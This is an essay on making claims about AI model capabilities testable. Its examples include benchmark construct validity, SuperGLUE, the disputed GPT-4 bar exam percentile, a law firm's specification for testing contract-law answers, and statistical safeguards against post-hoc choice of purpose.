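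Researchers can also check what a test measures by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations (2026)* describes two signs that several benchmarks measure one capability, such as mathematical reasoning. Models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should be less closely related to scores for different capabilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a contract law test correlate more strongly with reading comprehension scores than with scores on other contract law tests, the test is probably mislabeled.

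SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks whose name includes the words "general language understanding", is a well-known case. By June 2023 the best model scored 91.3 on it, above the human baseline of 89.8. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, says that either machines had achieved general language understanding or the test had failed to capture it, and that most researchers had come to believe the latter. He adds that the large benchmarks of the time covered mainly written language between strangers and left out face-to-face conversation, in which people share a situation and can interrupt to ask what the other person means.

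Schlangen also argues that better questions would not be enough, because a correct answer can indicate understanding in two ways. Testers treat it as a symptom of something inside the system, while people in ordinary life treat it more as a commitment. When a colleague says she has understood the instructions, others can ask for her reasons and hold her responsible if she was wrong. Schlangen doubts that a system can make such a commitment without a human behind it. Even if he is right, a company can make the commitment for its system, so a claim meant to persuade people to rely on a system should name who will be responsible if the system is wrong.

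### The bar exam

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, went beyond its evidence. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first made the claim had compared the model's reported score of 297 with the scores of people who took the exam in Illinois in February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower than people taking it for the first time.

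Eric Martinez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that GPT-4 scored nearer the 68th percentile of test-takers on the bar exam. The original researchers rejected his conclusion. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* gives a figure closer to the 60th percentile among first-time test-takers. It also quotes Martinez as saying that the right comparison depends on what the percentile is for. To show how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers, he would compare it only with people who passed.

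Much of the trouble came from comparing GPT-4 with exam candidates without saying which ones, and then treating success in an exam as evidence of competence in legal work. A reader can check the claim that "GPT-4 scored 297, which is higher than about 60% of first-time candidates." That claim would help someone who wanted to know whether the model could pass the exam, but not a client who needed legal advice.

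### Rewriting "this model understands contract law"

Suppose a vendor tells a law firm that its model understands contract law. The firm wants the model to draft answers to its lawyers' questions about supply contracts. The table turns the vendor's claim into one the firm could test. The numbers are only examples.

| Part of the claim | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| "This model" | The version of 1 December 2026, with the firm's case database and a fixed set of instructions, before any lawyer corrects its answers |
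| "contract law" | Supply contracts between businesses under English law |
| "understands" | Correctly says what the law is, why it leads to a certain result, and what would change if a clause or a fact were different |
| Purpose | Drafting answers that a lawyer will check before anyone relies on them |
| Questions | 1,000 of each of the three kinds, each from a different past file, none of which the vendor has seen |
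| Pass mark | A true average of at least 0.85 on each kind, with 95% confidence |
| Ridiculous answers | Citing a case that doesn't exist, or naming the wrong party as the one in breach, in fewer than 0.1% of answers, with 95% confidence |
| Alternatives to rule out | The model repeats memorised answers or copies the outcome of the most similar case |
| Expiry | The claim lapses when the model, the database or the instructions change |

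With 1,000 questions of each kind, the margin is about 0.04, so the model needs an observed average of about 0.89 on each. It must also give no ridiculous answers to any of the 3,000 questions. To rule out copying, the firm can include pairs of questions that differ in one detail. For example, one contract might require the supplier to give 30 days' notice to end the agreement and the other 90 days, with the supplier giving 60 days' notice in both cases. A model that copies the outcome of the most similar case will probably give the same answer to both.

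Few firms have 3,000 suitable files. A firm that had 300 and found no ridiculous answers could say only that the rate of such answers is below 1%, and the margin for each kind of question would grow to about 0.12. The firm would then have to make a weaker claim or find more questions, perhaps by sharing them with other firms.

The claim covers drafts, so it doesn't establish how good the answers will be after a lawyer checks them. Reynolds shows why the firm can't work this out by combining two impressive figures from separate studies. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. If the model also overlooks a crucial case in a fifth of its memos, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective because of an error that neither study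 measured. Vendors made a similar mistake when they advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched reliable databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, found hallucinations in more than 17% of the answers from two leading tools.

A model that passes the firm's test may still not meet the needs of the litigator, who has to know how a court would treat an unusual clause. He can see this from the wording of the claim, which specifies the contracts, questions and uses it covers. Someone with a model-based account of understanding may say that passing the test is only evidence of understanding, but can still agree with the firm about whether the model passed.

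### Wording a claim about explanation

The claim "The chatbot explained to patients why their ankles swelled" also needs to be more specific before it can be tested. It should say who the patients are, what they should be able to work out afterwards and whether the explanation must be correct. It should also state the contrast, because a patient may be asking why her ankles swelled and not her hands, or why they swelled on this drug but not on the last one.

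Barman and colleagues describe a test that fits such claims, adapted from a proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues. In the original, a teacher, who may be an AI system, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions them both. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Barman and colleagues object that both could be equally wrong, and that a teacher who understands the theory could fail because the student learns poorly. They would test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher's understanding separately.

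For the chatbot, the claim could be that when adults without medical training who take amlodipine read its text, their share of correct answers rises by at least 30 percentage points. One question might be what would probably happen to the swelling on a lower dose. Pharmacists should also check the text, since patients can learn to give the expected answers from a text that is partly wrong. If the clinic wants to know whether the chatbot is worth having, it should give a similar group of patients the printed leaflet and compare the improvements.

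If the claim is about why the system gave some advice, the tester has to check both patients' scores and whether the account is faithful to how the system produced the advice.

### Who should choose the purpose, and when?

A developer whose model fails the law firm's test could look through the results, find that the model did well on questions about delivery dates, and announce that it understands delivery dates. Even if that is true, the test doesn't properly support it, because a model will usually do well on some group of questions by luck. Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 separate purposes, each at 95% confidence, and the model's true performance is just below every pass mark. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer should report all 20 tests or require much stronger evidence from each. The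 result about delivery dates can still suggest a new test with new questions.

In Reynolds's example, the firm fixes its rule before it sees any results. The rule supports using the assistant for a type of request only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have a serious defect, and no memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. One defective memo in 200 satisfies the 3% limit, since the upper limit on the true rate is then about 2.4%. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two of 200 memos are defective, the upper limit rises to 3.1%, and the claim is unresolved. For requests about how much notice an employer must give, 18 of 200 are defective, which defeats the claim. The firm can't then redefine the permitted requests as the ones that went well, but it can fall back on a more limited use it named beforehand, such as letting the assistant only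 suggest searches.

Even with a fixed rule, someone can choose an easy purpose at the start. The developer has a motive to do this, so it shouldn't choose the purpose when the answer decides whether people will use the system. Reynolds has the firm justify the 3% limit, because the firm knows its own cases and bears professional responsibility for the memos. This works well when the organisation using the system also suffers from its mistakes, but less well when the harm falls on others, as when a hospital manager wants a system mainly to save money. In that case, a regulator or professional body should set at least the minimum purpose and pass mark, after consulting patients or whoever else would be affected. Barman and colleagues have a similar division of labour in mind for science, with experts in each field writing the tests and an independent group supervising them.

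Leyton-Brown and Shoham would let people add to the list of ridiculous answers after a system is in use, because nobody can foresee them all. The purpose can still be fixed in advance, since adding an answer makes the test harder for the developer to pass, while changing the purpose afterwards usually makes it easier. If the law firm finds the model citing a statute that Parliament has repealed, it can add that mistake to the list and test the model again with new questions.
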